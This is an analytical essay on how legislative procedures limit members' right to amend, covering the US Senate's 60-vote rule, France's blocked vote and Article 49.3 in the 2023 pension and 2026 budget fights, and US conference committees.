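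On June 4, Merkley offered an amendment to require congressional authorization for President Trump's planned White House ballroom. As Shutt and Figueroa report, Paul objected that the subject fell outside the Judiciary Committee's jurisdiction. Merkley's motion to waive the objection won a majority, 53 to 46, but needed 60 votes, so the amendment failed. The roll call reproduced by ARLnow has the same figures, while the Senate Periodical Press Gallery (2026) gives 52 to 47.

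Merkley was in much the same position as the senator who wants to cut the road budget to 50, because his amendment needed 60 votes while the bill needed only a simple majority. But his amendment needed 60 because it did not comply with the budget rules, not because Thune had demanded that threshold in exchange for a vote. An amendment that complied would have needed only a majority.

The restrictions had also hurt the bill's drafters. In May, the Senate parliamentarian advised that $1 billion in Secret Service funding connected to the ballroom broke the Byrd rule, which limits what a reconciliation bill may include. Roll Call (2026) reports that the provision, as drafted, would almost certainly have to be removed. According to Democrats, the problem was again the Judiciary Committee's jurisdiction. Either party can use the budget rules against the other, whereas a leader who secures a 60-vote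 threshold can choose which amendments must meet it.

The majority still has some control because it decides whether to use reconciliation and what the bill covers. A narrow bill leaves more amendments open to objection.

A majority that falls short of 60 may also exaggerate support for an amendment, because senators who know it will fail can vote for it without having to live with the result. Seven Republicans backed Merkley, according to the Washington Examiner's *Seven Senate Republicans support blocking construction of Trump’s ballroom* (2026). The same day's votes on the Justice Department's "anti-weaponization" fund, meant to pay people who say they were wrongly prosecuted, give some reason to suspect that some of them did so because the amendment would fail. Schumer's motion against the fund needed only a simple majority and failed by 49 to 50, with three Republicans in favor. When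 Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, tried to redirect the fund's money, he needed 60 votes and got 15, 12 of them from Republicans, as Semafor reports. But Schumer's motion would also have sent the whole bill back to committee, which gave Republicans who disliked the fund another reason to vote against it.

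## The French blocked vote

Under Article 44.3 of the Constitution, a French government can use the *blocked vote* to prevent the chamber from voting on members' amendments, even after letting members offer them and argue for them. By contrast, a US majority leader who fills the amendment tree stops other senators from offering amendments.

### One vote on the government's version

Article 44 begins by giving members of Parliament and the government the right to amend. Its third paragraph allows the government to ask for a single vote on all or part of the text under discussion. The text then includes only the amendments that the government has proposed or accepted. The full wording is in the case file for the Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2023-849 DC* (2023). (The Conseil, or Constitutional Council, checks French laws against the Constitution.)

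Only the government can demand a blocked vote. Article 44 does not require the chamber's agreement or set a deadline, so a minister can let members vote on amendments one at a time for days and make the demand once the votes become too slow or too risky. The government decides how much of the bill the single vote will cover and which amendments to keep, and it can add new ones. Members can still present the other amendments, but they can only vote to accept or reject the package.

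Under Article 44's blocked vote, French members can remove a provision they dislike only by voting down everything packaged with it. US senators facing a full amendment tree can still try to table one of the leader's amendments.

### Why bundling works

Suppose a bill has two provisions. The deciding member values provision A at +3 and provision B at −2, and having no bill is worth 0 to her. If the chamber votes on each provision separately, she keeps A, strikes B and ends up with +3. If the government demands a single vote on both, the package is worth +1 to her, so she votes yes and the government gets B, which would have lost on its own.

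The package passes as long as A benefits her more than B harms her. If A is worth 3 to her and B is worth −4, the package is worth −1 and she rejects it. The government then loses both provisions, and she loses A. A government that expects this can accept an amendment that softens B, but it only has to reduce B's harm to her below 3, whereas separate votes would have let her remove B altogether.

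The government therefore benefits from being able to choose which part of the text the vote covers. A blocked vote on B alone would fail, so the government needs to combine B with something the deciding member wants more than she dislikes B. It also needs to know roughly how she values each provision. If it assumes she values B at −2 when she actually values it at −4, she may reject the package, and the government would lose both provisions.

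With more than one member, a single vote can even pass a bill in which every provision would have lost separately:

| | Provision A | Provision B | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | +3 | −2 | +1 |
| Second member | −2 | +3 | +1 |
| Third member | −2 | −2 | −4 |
| Result | Fails, 1–2 | Fails, 1–2 | Passes, 2–1 |

In this case, the three members together lose more than they gain. But if the third member lost only 0.5 on each provision, the package would leave the group better off, and separate votes would defeat a worthwhile compromise. The same blocked vote procedure can therefore hold a bargain together or force through something unpopular.

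### A right to present amendments

*Amendement n° 380* (Ravier, Anthoine and colleagues, 2021), a proposal to repeal the blocked-vote clause, explains that members debate amendments during a blocked vote but do not vote on them. The Constitutional Council's rulings suggest that this kind of amendment right can satisfy the Constitution even when using it changes nothing.

In a 2003 case, senators complained that the Senate had passed an elections bill exactly as it came from the National Assembly, the other chamber. The Conseil constitutionnel replied that members had presented many amendments in committee and on the floor, and that the Senate's failure to adopt any of them did not make the procedure invalid. The case was not about a blocked vote, but the Council focused on whether senators could present amendments and gave much less weight to whether those amendments had any chance of passing.

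The Council has also tolerated some outright exclusions. In January 1994, it found that the Senate had wrongly excluded 46 amendments as unrelated to a criminal-law bill. It accepted that this infringed the right to amend, but did not consider the infringement serious enough to invalidate the law. A week earlier, it had reached the same result for 69 amendments to another bill, some of which the Senate might have excluded without proper justification.

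The main test comes from a 1995 case about a social security reform. Senators had filed more than 2,800 amendments. A committee that supported the bill then moved to reject it, because rejection would end the debate and send the bill to a joint committee of the two chambers. The Council held that the right to amend must be fully respected, but that members and the government must be free to use the procedures available to them. Neither side may make "manifestly excessive" use of its rights. The Council let the maneuver stand, adding that combining several lawful procedures to speed up a bill does not, by itself, make the process unconstitutional.

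A 2006 ruling seems more protective of the right to amend. It requires that members be able to use the right fully when each chamber first considers a bill, subject to rules on admissibility and a link to the bill's subject. But it also lists Article 44 among the articles that set conditions on the right, which suggests that the Council sees the blocked vote as one of the right's built-in limits.

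### How often governments use it

In December 2009, Marie-Jo Zimmermann (2009), in *Question écrite n° 67418*, asked the government how often it had used the blocked vote in five particular years. She belonged to the governing party, but she complained that the government was using the procedure more and more and that it damaged democratic debate. The president of the Assembly had recently protested too, she said. The minister for relations with Parliament replied in March 2010 with these figures:

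| Year | National Assembly | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 38 | 7 |
| 1995 | 1 | 1 |
| 1999 | 2 | 2 |
| 2004 | 1 | 5 |
| 2009 | 20 | 4 |

The figures support Zimmermann's complaint for the Assembly, where the count rose from 1 in 2004 to 20 in 2009, still well below the 38 of 1991. In the Senate, it fell slightly between 2004 and 2009. Five selected years can't establish a trend. The totals may also count a bill with several blocked votes more than once, because Zimmermann asked how many texts were affected, but the minister's reply refers to applications of the clause.

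Ravier and colleagues wrote in March 2021 that governments had used the blocked vote more than 250 times since the Fifth Republic began in 1958, but not at all since 2010. The total is plausible, since the minister's five years alone account for 81. The ten-year gap may not hold for the Senate. In the Sénat's official summary record, the *Compte rendu analytique officiel* (2023), Senator Guillaume Gontard repeated a colleague's protest from March 2018, when Philippe Bas objected to the government's use of special procedural powers on a bill about farmers' pensions. Gontard did not say which powers, so this is only weak evidence against the gap. The blocked vote was back in the Senate by March 2023, for a much larger pension bill.

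### The Senate's pension debate of March 2023

The bill raised the legal retirement age from 62 to 64. The government had written it as an amendment to that year's social security finance law, which limited the Assembly's first reading to 20 days and the Senate's to 15. The Assembly ran out of time, and the bill moved to the Senate.

On the morning of Friday, March 10, senators debated an amendment from René-Paul Savary and Élisabeth Doineau, two of the rapporteurs, who handle a bill for a committee. It would have kept early retirement at 60 for workers with a permanent incapacity. Labor Minister Olivier Dussopt opposed the amendment and put its cost at 250 to 260 million euros a year. Senators on the left and right said they would vote for it anyway. Dussopt acknowledged that the Senate could adopt it despite his opposition, although the joint committee might later remove it. Under a blocked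 vote, his opposition would have kept the amendment out of the text.

Ten senators besides the rapporteurs had spoken when the presiding officer announced that eleven second-degree amendments had just arrived. Dussopt invoked Article 44.2, a separate power that lets the government refuse debate on any amendment the committee has not already seen. Laurence Cohen, a senator on the left, pointed out that the committee could not have seen them because nobody had called a meeting. Savary answered that the committee had adopted the original amendment on February 28, which left ten days to propose changes.

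Dussopt gave two reasons for his decision, according to the Sénat. The night before, senators had presented 140 second-degree amendments about consulting one body or another, then withdrawn them all. He said the new batch mostly added occupations, such as driving instructors, to a list. One amendment covered schoolteachers, although the scheme did not apply to public employees. He asked whether the amendments had any purpose other than delaying the vote.

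Patrick Kanner, an opponent of the bill, called Article 44.2 a tactical nuclear weapon and the blocked vote a strategic one. He said Dussopt should tell the Senate as soon as possible if he meant to use the blocked vote. Gontard responded to the charge of obstruction by saying his group had filed only one of the new amendments. By his count, just under 1,000 amendments to the bill remained.

Dussopt demanded the blocked vote the same day, according to *Réforme des retraites les sénateurs adoptent le texte*, a press report reposted by the union federation FSU. He made the demand in the morning, according to *Réforme des retraites*, a press release from another union, Force ouvrière. Senators would therefore go straight to a vote on the whole bill, without waiting for the debate to finish as planned on Sunday evening.

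Senators kept presenting amendments on Saturday. The Sénat's *Compte rendu intégral* (2023), the verbatim record, lists two identical amendments at the start of the sitting, which their sponsors withdrew. The Senate passed the bill at 11:35 that night, by 195 votes to 112 according to Force ouvrière.

A vote on a package does not prove that a majority supported each part of it, but the government probably didn't need the package to get the higher retirement age through the Senate. On Friday morning, before the government demanded the blocked vote, the communist senator Fabien Gay reproached his colleagues for having just voted to make millions of people retire later. The blocked vote mainly disposed of the remaining amendments. Most of them may have had no chance, but senators could no longer adopt any of them against the minister's wishes, even one with the kind of cross-party support that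 the incapacity amendment had.

On March 16, the Senate approved the joint committee's version, 193 to 114. Members may amend such a version only with the government's agreement, so this was close to a blocked vote, though no one had to request one. That afternoon, the government used Article 49.3 to get the bill through the Assembly.

More than sixty senators from three left-wing groups challenged the law before the Constitutional Council. During the Friday sitting, Pierre Ouzoulias had warned Dussopt that the Council would examine the debates in detail and that his use of procedure put part of the bill at risk. CMS's *Le Conseil constitutionnel valide l’essentiel de la réforme des retraites*, a law firm's summary, reports that the challenge to the blocked vote failed. According to a press release on the Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2023-849 DC du 14 avril 2023* (2023), the Council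 found that none of the procedures had substantially damaged the clarity and sincerity of the debate. It considered their combined use unusual, but a response to the conditions of the debate and not a breach of the Constitution. The Council did strike out six groups of provisions because they did not belong in a social security finance law.

### Proposals to repeal the clause

Members of the Assembly have tried to delete Article 44.3 from the Constitution. In June 2018, Untermaier, Vainqueur-Christophe and colleagues proposed this unsuccessfully in *Amendement n° CL480*. They objected that a government can make approval of a whole bill depend on accepting one sensitive measure, which they called a "take it or leave it" weapon.

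Ravier and colleagues tried again in March 2021 and also failed. They argued that Article 49.3 at least saves time and exposes the government to a vote that could remove it from office, while the blocked vote does neither. Members still debate every amendment, so in their view the blocked vote only suppresses the opposition's right to amend and feeds the familiar complaint that Parliament talks for nothing.

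The 2023 debate casts doubt on the proposal's claim about time, because the Senate finished about a day earlier than planned. One reason may be that senators have less to explain when an amendment will not get a vote. They had spent much of the discussion of the incapacity amendment explaining how they would vote. The proposal's claim about the lack of risk is better supported. A government that misjudges the chamber can lose the bill, as it does when provision B is worth −4, but it stays in office.

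Governments usually defend the clause as a way to protect Parliament from obstruction. Ravier and colleagues acknowledge that this is its purpose in theory, and Dussopt made the same argument when he excluded the late amendments in 2023. The minister who answered Zimmermann provided only the table and offered no defense. Obstruction is a real problem when senators file 140 amendments and then withdraw every one, and it gives a government a reason to limit the time spent on amendments. It is a weaker reason for letting the government choose which ones survive, because the single vote that disposes of 140 delaying amendments can also dispose of one that a majority wants.

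## Article 49.3 and the threat of the government's fall

If a French government doubts it can win even a blocked vote in the National Assembly, the prime minister can stake the government's survival on the text under Article 49.3 of the Constitution. The text then counts as adopted unless the Assembly votes the government out, so members who want a different text can stop this one only by bringing down the government.

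### From the cabinet to adoption

Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu used Article 49.3 on January 30, 2026, for the last reading of that year's state budget. According to the Assemblée nationale's official record, *Séance du vendredi 30 janvier 2026* (2026), the sitting opened at 9:05 a.m., paused for two minutes and ended at 9:08. Lecornu said that France had to have a budget and staked his government on the bill while members of the finance committee were still walking in.

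The cabinet has to discuss invoking Article 49.3 before the prime minister can do so (Revue Politique et Parlementaire, 2022). The discussion doesn't oblige him to invoke it, so he can clear it with the cabinet before negotiating with the parties.

The prime minister's declaration under Article 49.3 stops the debate at once. The Assembly prints the text he has chosen as an annex to the record of the sitting, and only that version counts. The government can leave out amendments that members have adopted and include changes they have never voted on.

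Members then have 24 hours to file a censure motion. A tenth of them must sign it, which is 58 when no seat is vacant, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Fiche 64 Responsabilité du Gouvernement*. If nobody files one, the text counts as adopted without any vote.

A censure motion needs the votes of an absolute majority of the Assembly's members to pass, and only members in favor of it vote. Abstaining or being absent therefore has the same effect as supporting the government. Suppose 48 members of a 100-seat chamber oppose a text, 40 support it and 12 abstain. In an ordinary vote, the text fails by 48 to 40. Under Article 49.3, the text passes even if all 48 opponents vote for censure, because they are three votes short of the 51 needed to bring down the government.

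| | Blocked vote | Article 49.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the government can use it | Either chamber | National Assembly only |
| Who chooses the amendments | The government | The government |
| Debate on other amendments | Continues, but without votes on them | Stops at once |
| What members vote on | The government's version of the text | Whether to remove the government, if anyone files a motion |
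| Votes needed | More for the text than against it | None for the text; an absolute majority to stop it |
| If the government loses | It loses the text | It loses the text and office |

Governments used the provision 120 times between 1958 and the start of December 2026, according to the magazine article *Retour du 49.3* (Causeur, 2026). That total matches Revue Politique et Parlementaire's count of 89 in October 2022 plus the 31 later uses Causeur lists: 23 by Élisabeth Borne, one by Michel Barnier, four by François Bayrou and three by Lecornu. Michel Rocard used it most, 28 times between 1988 and 1991.

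These figures count every use of the article, even when several were on the same bill. Borne's 23 uses covered only six texts, because a government may need the article several times to get one budget through its separate parts and readings. Budgets also account for most of the recent uses, partly because a limit on its use that France adopted in 2008 does not apply to them.

### What the threat is worth

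Under Article 49.3, members who insist on an amendment risk the government's fall. John Huber's *The Vote of Confidence in Parliamentary Democracies* (1996) models this kind of threat. In the model, the prime minister can respond to whatever the majority proposes with a final proposal and tie it to the government's survival. Members then have to weigh the policy against the consequences of a fall. Using the procedure also hurts the prime minister politically, so she won't use it for trivial gains.

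In the road-budget example, the status quo is 20 and the government wants 90, but the deciding member, whose ideal is 50, accepts nothing above 80. Now suppose the government's fall would be as bad for her as a 10-point move away from her ideal. Rejecting the text would leave the budget 30 points from her ideal and also bring down the government, which together are as bad for her as a budget 40 points away. She therefore accepts budgets as high as 90, and the government gets what it wants.

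The threat also works where a plain take-it-or-leave-it offer would not:

| Status quo | Plain take-it-or-leave-it offer | If the fall costs her 10 | If she gains 10 from the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 20 | 80 | 90 | 70 |
| 40 | 60 | 70 | 50 |
| 50 | 50 | 60 | She accepts no text |

Even when the status quo is already at her ideal of 50, a government that can threaten to fall can move her to 60.

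The government may not have to use Article 49.3 at all. Suppose using it would be as bad for the prime minister as a 15-point loss on the text. If members amend the text to 50, she gains 40 points by forcing it back to 90, so she does. If they stop at 75, she would gain only 15, which merely offsets the loss, so she has no reason to use the procedure. Members who expect this will settle for 75. The text ends up 25 points higher than it would otherwise have been, even though nobody has invoked Article 49.3 and every amendment has had a free vote. A count of 120 uses does not include cases like this.

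### When members want the government to fall

Huber's model fits a government whose own majority wants it to survive. France had such a government from 2017 to 2022, and it used Article 49.3 once. The 31 later uses came after the June 2022 elections produced an Assembly with no absolute majority.

Marine Le Pen, who then led the far-right National Rally's members in the Assembly, objected to this on principle in January 2026. In the Assemblée nationale's *Séance du vendredi 23 janvier 2026* (2026), she argued that Article 49.3 exists to hold a majority together on a difficult text, and that using it to get around the lasting absence of a majority was legal but an abuse of the Constitution. Lecornu replied that it exists precisely for moments without a stable majority, when "someone has to take responsibility".

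In the model, Article 49.3 can weaken the government's bargaining position if the deciding member would gain from its fall. If she would gain 10, she accepts nothing above 70, which is less than the government could get from a plain take-it-or-leave-it offer. If she would gain 30, she accepts only 50, her ideal. If she would gain more than 30, no text can save the government, even one she wrote herself.

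Some members were probably in that position in 2026. La France insoumise, a left-wing party, had been calling for President Macron's resignation for 18 months, so it is hard to imagine a budget that would have persuaded it to spare his prime minister. Other members faced pressure in both directions. Le Pen accused those who refused to censure Lecornu of fearing new elections. If she was right, they had a reason to keep him in office. But she also warned that voters would punish them for sparing him, according to Cyprus Mail's *French government survives no confidence votes over budget* (2026), and a member who believed her had less to lose from his fall.

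Barnier either got this calculation wrong or had no good option left. In December 2024, he used Article 49.3 on the social security budget, and the left and the National Rally voted together to remove him. They could reject both his text and his government in one vote without agreeing on a budget themselves.

His successor, Bayrou, used the article four times in February 2025 to pass both the state and social security budgets. The Socialists did not support the no-confidence motions that followed. Éric Coquerel, the La France insoumise member who chairs the finance committee, later said that in return they had got pension talks that failed and 4,000 teaching posts that the 2026 budget later cut. Bayrou lost office in September 2025 in a separate confidence vote.

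After Barnier, a prime minister had good reason to be cautious. Suppose the deciding member is equally likely to lose 10 or gain 10 if the government falls. A text at 90 then fails half the time, which leaves the government out of office and the budget at 20. A text at 70 always passes. Most governments would choose 70, so members can get a better text from a government that is unsure whether they want it to survive than from one with a secure majority.

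### Lecornu's pledge

In early October 2025, Lecornu promised not to use Article 49.3. Public Sénat's *Budget : Sébastien Lecornu déclenche un nouveau 49.3* reports that he did so at the Socialists' request, and Free Malaysia Today's *French PM forces final budget through parliament* (2026) that he hoped to avoid the fate of his two predecessors. He called the promise a guarantee that the Assembly would finish its debates and vote, in a passage Le Pen later read back to him.

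If members believe a promise like this, they can amend the road budget to 50 without expecting the government to restore 90. The government kept its promise for one of the two budgets, the social security budget, which the Assembly passed with Socialist support (The Connexion, *Prime Minister to force 2026 budget through without a vote*, 2026).

Talks on the state budget collapsed in December, and it still had no majority after more than three months of debate. Explaining the failure to the Assembly on January 23, Lecornu said that once the press began to mention Article 49.3 again, some members went on obstructing, some stopped coming to negotiations, and others assumed that the government would take over in the end.

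He had an obvious interest in blaming the members, but the mechanism is plausible. A member who expects the government to impose a text gains little from agreeing to an unpopular compromise in the chamber. She may do better to avoid blame for the compromise and bargain over the imposed text instead. A pledge that members don't fully believe could therefore fail even if the prime minister means to keep it.

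Coquerel said he had never believed it. He thought the government would let members make only superficial changes to the budget.

### Three uses and six censure votes

Lecornu announced on January 19 that he would break his pledge not to use Article 49.3, and he first used it the next day, on the revenue part of the budget. Each of the three uses drew two censure motions, one from La France insoumise, the Greens and the Communists, and the other from the National Rally and its allies.

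| Date of use | What Lecornu staked the government on | Date of votes | Left's motion | National Rally's motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 20 | Revenue part | January 23 | 269 | 142 |
| January 23 | Spending part and the whole bill | January 27 | 267 | 140 |
| January 30 | The whole bill, at its final reading | February 2 | 260 | 135 |

The figures for January 23 come from the official record, those for January 27 from Boursorama's *France-Lecornu résiste à nouveau à la censure sur le budget*, and those for February 2 from Particle.news' *Lecornu Survives No-Confidence Bids as France's 2026 Budget Is Adopted*.

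The majority required on January 23 was 288, which means that two or three of the Assembly's 577 seats were vacant. On January 27, Boursorama put it at 289, the figure when every seat is filled. The difference did not affect the result that day, since the left's motion was at least 21 votes short.

On January 23, the left's motion fell only 19 votes short. The National Rally and its allies had 142 votes for their own motion and evidently backed the left's too, so most of the support for the left's motion must have come from outside the three groups that filed it. The missing votes belonged to the Socialists, whom Jean-Luc Mélenchon, the founder of La France insoumise, accused of depriving the opposition of 65 votes. By his count, fewer than a third of those votes could have brought down the government.

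The counting rule also mattered, because under Article 49.3 the Socialists could let the budget through without voting for it. If they had abstained in an ordinary vote, the 269 members who wanted to censure Lecornu would presumably have voted against the budget. At most about 240 members would have been left to vote for it, and it would have failed. The same would have happened in a blocked vote.

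In the morning, Lecornu told members that using Article 49.3 could no longer be a reflex. Benjamin Lucas-Lundy, a Green member, asked whether that was why he was about to use it twice more. The first part of the budget was considered adopted at noon, and at 12:30 Lecornu invoked the article again in what he called a particularly empty chamber.

### What the Socialists got

Cyprus Mail reports that Lecornu made last-minute concessions in January so that the Socialists would not topple him if he used Article 49.3. They had asked him to pledge not to use it, so in effect he traded the concessions for release from that pledge.

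For the Socialists, Laurent Baumel said that his group had won substantial changes. He also thought that giving up Article 49.3, even for a while, had given debates in the chamber a real effect. Coquerel went through the concessions one by one and was less impressed:

| Concession | Coquerel's answer |
|---|---|
| One-euro meals for all students, at a cost of €80 million | Funding for student life falls by €195 million over two years |
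| A €50 increase in an income supplement for low-paid workers | The solidarity budget still falls by €418 million |
| 800 more assistants for disabled pupils, at €25 million | Many of the posts will stay empty because the pay and status are poor |
| No €200 million saving on housing benefit | The housing budget still falls by €714 million |
| Income tax thresholds that rise with inflation, and a 10% tax deduction that pensioners keep | Parliament had already voted for both |

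Coquerel wanted the Socialists to vote for censure, so he had good reason to play down what they had won. His first four answers don't show that the concessions were worthless, since the same cuts would have been worse without them. His last answer is the most interesting because it concerns changes that Parliament had already voted for. The government could have dropped these changes from its text, so it could offer to keep them as a favor to the Socialists.

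In the Assemblée nationale's *Première séance du lundi 02 février 2026* (2026), Michel Castellani, like the Socialists, claimed credit for the two tax measures, listing them among his small centrist group's achievements. Nicolas Ray, a conservative, thanked the government for sparing working people any tax increase. He denied that this was a Socialist budget, because it lacked the kind of wealth tax the left wanted and the Socialists would have voted for a budget of their own.

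Other members of the governing coalition got less. Félicie Gérard, speaking for the center-right Horizons group, complained that French companies were paying for the Socialists' support. The government had kept a special tax on large firms and canceled a cut in another business tax. In the same speech, she announced that her group would again not vote for censure. The government could therefore ignore her objections without risking its survival.

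La France insoumise would have voted for censure almost whatever the budget contained, so the government had nothing to gain by offering it concessions. Groups get concessions under Article 49.3 when their decision to censure depends on the text and their votes could complete a majority. With an effective amendment right, even a group with no influence over the government's survival can propose a change and win a vote on it.

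### What became of the Senate's changes

The Senate cannot censure the government, so it had no such threat to bargain with. Some of its preferences still reached the final budget. On January 23, Lecornu said he had kept looking for a compromise to the end, including with the Senate on local government finances. Castellani reported that the savings demanded of local authorities had fallen to about €2 billion, half the original figure.

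Marc Fesneau, speaking for the centrist Democrats, regretted that the Senate had shifted too much of this burden onto groupings of municipalities. He warned that the country could suffer the consequences within the year, which suggests that the change was still in the text. But the Senate's earlier amendments could stay there only because the government chose to keep them.

On January 29, the Senate rejected the budget by 203 votes to 32 without debating its contents. This made it easier for the government to finish, because at the final reading the Constitution lets the Assembly return to its own last version, along with any amendments the Senate has just adopted. By rejecting the whole bill, senators had adopted no amendments, so Lecornu could go back to the Assembly the next morning with the version that had counted as adopted on January 27.

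Senators might have achieved little by amending the bill, since the government could have ignored their changes. But the amendments would at least have given the Socialists and others specific changes to bargain over before the last censure vote.

### The 2027 budget and the choice of partner

By December 2026, Lecornu was preparing to use the article again. The Assembly had rejected both 2027 budgets at first reading. The government's original version of the state budget then went to the Senate, as RTL's *Budget 2027 : retour à la copie du gouvernement, examen au Sénat* (2026) reports, so any amendments members had made were lost.

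The cabinet authorized the use of Article 49.3 for both budgets on December 2. Libnanews' *Budgets 2027 : le gouvernement français ouvre la voie au 49.3* notes that Lecornu had not yet staked his government on either. The social security budget was due back in the Assembly on December 8, and the Senate planned to vote on the state budget the next day.

Lecornu wanted to add new measures first. According to LCP's *Budget 2027* (2026), the measures would depend on his talks with the parties and on the rest of the Senate's debate. Article 49.3 would let him include them. He was also considering *ordonnances*, decrees that would put the budget into effect without a vote in Parliament, but these would probably have to use the original October text.

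This gave his opponents a reason to prefer Article 49.3. If they believed he would otherwise impose the October text by decree, Article 49.3 would at least get them a few concessions. Coquerel had accused him of the same tactic in January, saying the government had raised the threat of *ordonnances* only to make Article 49.3 easier to accept.

The government could also make the fallback look worse. If no budget passes, a special law carries over the previous year's spending. *Budget : 49.3, ordonnances, loi spéciale... comment sortir de l'impasse ?* (2026), in the travel-trade publication TourMaG, reports the budget minister's staff as saying that this would block more than €30 billion in support and commitments and add at least €15 billion to the deficit. These estimates come from officials who wanted a budget to pass. In January, Coquerel had argued that a special law allows the government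 to spend as much as in the previous year, and that ministers chose to release only the minimum to put pressure on Parliament. If he was right, the government controlled part of the fallback as well as the text of the budget.

This time, Lecornu seemed to be looking to the National Rally. Boursorama's *Lecornu prêt à risquer la censure sur les budgets* (2026) reports that he had ruled out the tax changes the Socialists wanted. The National Rally's Sébastien Chenu said his party would accept neither tax increases nor pensions that fail to keep up with inflation. Le Pen, by then her party's candidate in the presidential election due the following spring, had said several times that she would rather let an imperfect budget through.

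Lecornu said he did not expect a formal agreement. He praised the Senate for voting to keep pensions in line with inflation, which met one of Chenu's conditions, and to reduce a tax deduction for pensioners, which fit less well with the other condition. Neither change needed a separate Assembly vote to be included in the final text.

The January votes suggest that if the National Rally spares Lecornu, he can survive a censure motion that every Socialist supports, and so has much less reason to offer the Socialists concessions for their votes. Without the National Rally and its allies, the left's motion would have had about 127 votes. Support from all the Socialists, 65 by Mélenchon's count, would have raised that to about 192, still nearly 100 short of a majority.

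## Changing the text after amendments have passed

Some procedures let members offer amendments, debate them and pass them by simple majority, but then let someone else rewrite the text. These procedures fail to meet the fifth condition for an effective right, that an adopted change survives into the final text.

### A committee that gets the bill back

In the US Congress, the House and the Senate must pass a bill in identical words before it goes to the president. If their versions differ, they can appoint a conference committee, a group of members from each chamber who negotiate a single text. Both chambers then vote on the conference report, and neither can amend it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Resolving Legislative Differences in Congress* (2026), most of the negotiators, called conferees, come from the committees that originally considered the bill.

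Shepsle and Weingast (1987), in *The Institutional Foundations of Committee Power*, argued that congressional committees get their power from this second chance. A committee that can only act first, by writing a bill or refusing to, has little control once the bill reaches the floor, where members may turn it into something the committee likes less than existing law.

If the committee acts again after the chamber has amended a bill, it can block the bill or change the text. Only changing the text helps in the road-budget example, where the committee is the proposer and wants 90, the status quo is 20, and the chamber has amended the bill to 50. The committee prefers 50 to 20, so nobody would believe a threat to kill the bill. But if the conferees can change the figure, they can come back with 80. The deciding member then has to choose between 80 and 20, as she would have if nobody could have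 amended the bill.

The committee can't count on getting 80, because a majority of each chamber's conferees must sign the report and both chambers must pass it. If the other chamber's deciding member has an ideal of 45, she accepts nothing above 70, so the report can't exceed 70.

Conferees are also expected to stay within the range between the two versions. If one chamber passed 50 and the other passed 80, they can settle anywhere from 50 to 80, but if both passed 50, they have nothing to settle. A member who wants to protect her amendment should therefore try to get it into both versions, although even this may not be enough. Grossman, in *Tricameral Legislating*, complained that conferees increasingly removed provisions that both chambers had passed and added others that neither had. The Senate has a procedure for striking out material that goes beyond the two versions, and the House can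 reject provisions that would not have been germane to its bill, but neither procedure restores an amendment that the conferees dropped.

### When a veto is enough

The power to block a bill matters when the amended version would leave the committee worse off than existing law. Shepsle and Weingast show this with a three-member legislature, and a simplified version with numbers works like this:

| | Status quo | Committee's bill | Amended bill |
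|---|---|---|---|
| First member | 0 | −1 | +2 |
| Second member | 0 | +1 | +2 |
| Committee | 0 | +2 | −1 |

If the committee cannot kill the bill once it has been amended, the first two members pass the amendment and then the bill. The committee gets −1 and would have done better not to propose the bill. If the committee can kill the amended bill, a vote for the amendment is in effect a vote for the status quo. The second member realizes this and votes against an amendment she likes, because the unamended bill gives her +1 and the status quo gives her 0.

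Shepsle and Weingast meant this to explain why members so often seemed to defer to committees, even defeating amendments that most of them preferred. They thought members were often just being realistic, while many observers credited courtesy or respect for expertise. They gave the same explanation for the failure of discharge petitions, by which 218 House members can force a committee to release a bill. A discharged committee can no longer sit on the bill but may get another chance to stop it in conference.

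The first member may still offer the amendment, because she prefers the status quo to the committee's bill and may suspect that the second member won't risk voting against something popular. If she is right, the amendment passes, the committee kills the bill, and she gets 0 instead of −1. In that case an amendment right mainly helps someone who wants no bill.

Shepsle and Weingast examined the membership of conference committees from 1981 to 1983. On ordinary legislation, members from outside the relevant committees made up less than 1% of House conferees and about 1% of Senate conferees. In a sample of 27 of these conferences, subcommittee members held about 90% of the House places and nearly 80% of the Senate places. So a bill usually did return to the people who drafted it. The figures don't show how often they reversed the floor's changes. That would be hard to measure, because members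 who expect a reversal may make a deal with the committee before offering an amendment.

### Krehbiel's reply

Keith Krehbiel, another political scientist, challenged the theory later that year in their published exchange, *Why are Congressional Committees Powerful?* (Krehbiel, Shepsle and Weingast 1987). He argued that committees had never had a veto that their chamber could not get around. *Congressional Committees* (Evans 2011) summarizes his reasons. A chamber can avoid a conference by accepting the other chamber's text or by sending amendments back and forth. Under House rules, a majority of the conferees the Speaker chooses must support the House's version. Only a small fraction of bills go to conference.

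The last point was weaker in 1987 than it sounds. Shepsle and Weingast had already acknowledged that as many as three-quarters of laws did not go through a conference, but they said nearly all major laws did.

The ways around a conference are mostly open to leaders. Suppose the House has passed 50 and the Senate has sent the bill back at 80. If the Senate's changes involve taxes or spending, a House member who wants to insist on 50 generally can't move to do so. According to the Congressional Research Service, the only motion available at this stage is to go to conference, and the committee with jurisdiction must authorize it. Otherwise the House needs unanimous consent, a two-thirds vote that the Speaker agrees to hold, or a special rule from the Rules Committee. A majority with the Speaker on its side can easily bypass the committee, but one that formed for a single amendment against the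 leaders' wishes may not be able to.

Conferees are also difficult to discipline. Either chamber may vote to instruct them, but the instructions aren't binding. The first chamber to vote on a report can send it back for more negotiation. Once that chamber approves the report, the conference committee dissolves, and the second chamber can only accept or reject the result. A House majority that wants to restore 50 is therefore in a better position if the House votes first.

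The choice of conferees may be the best protection, because conferees who want 50 have no reason to return with 80. Emrich (2022), in *Conference Committee Structure and Majority Party Bias in U.S. States*, compared the ideology of more than 33,000 conference delegations with that of their chambers, in 41 state legislatures between 2005 and 2016. On average, the delegations resembled the whole chamber, as Krehbiel's work had predicted, and did not lean toward the majority party. Where the minority party had a say in appointments, it pulled delegations away from the majority party and toward the chamber's middle.

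This supports Krehbiel, but Emrich measured who the conferees were, not what they did to the bills. A delegation can also match its chamber on a general left-right scale while its members care far more than their colleagues about a particular issue, such as roads. Evans calls the evidence on conferences and committee power "mixed", which seems fair. A committed majority can stop a committee from rewriting its bill, but the Speaker and the Rules Committee control most of the tools it needs.

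### What replaced the conference

Congress has since moved away from conferences. Roll Call's *Conference calls a rare occurrence* (2022) reports that the number of conference reports fell from 66 in the 1995–96 Congress to three in the 2019–20 Congress. According to the Congressional Research Service, there have recently been fewer than five conferences per Congress.

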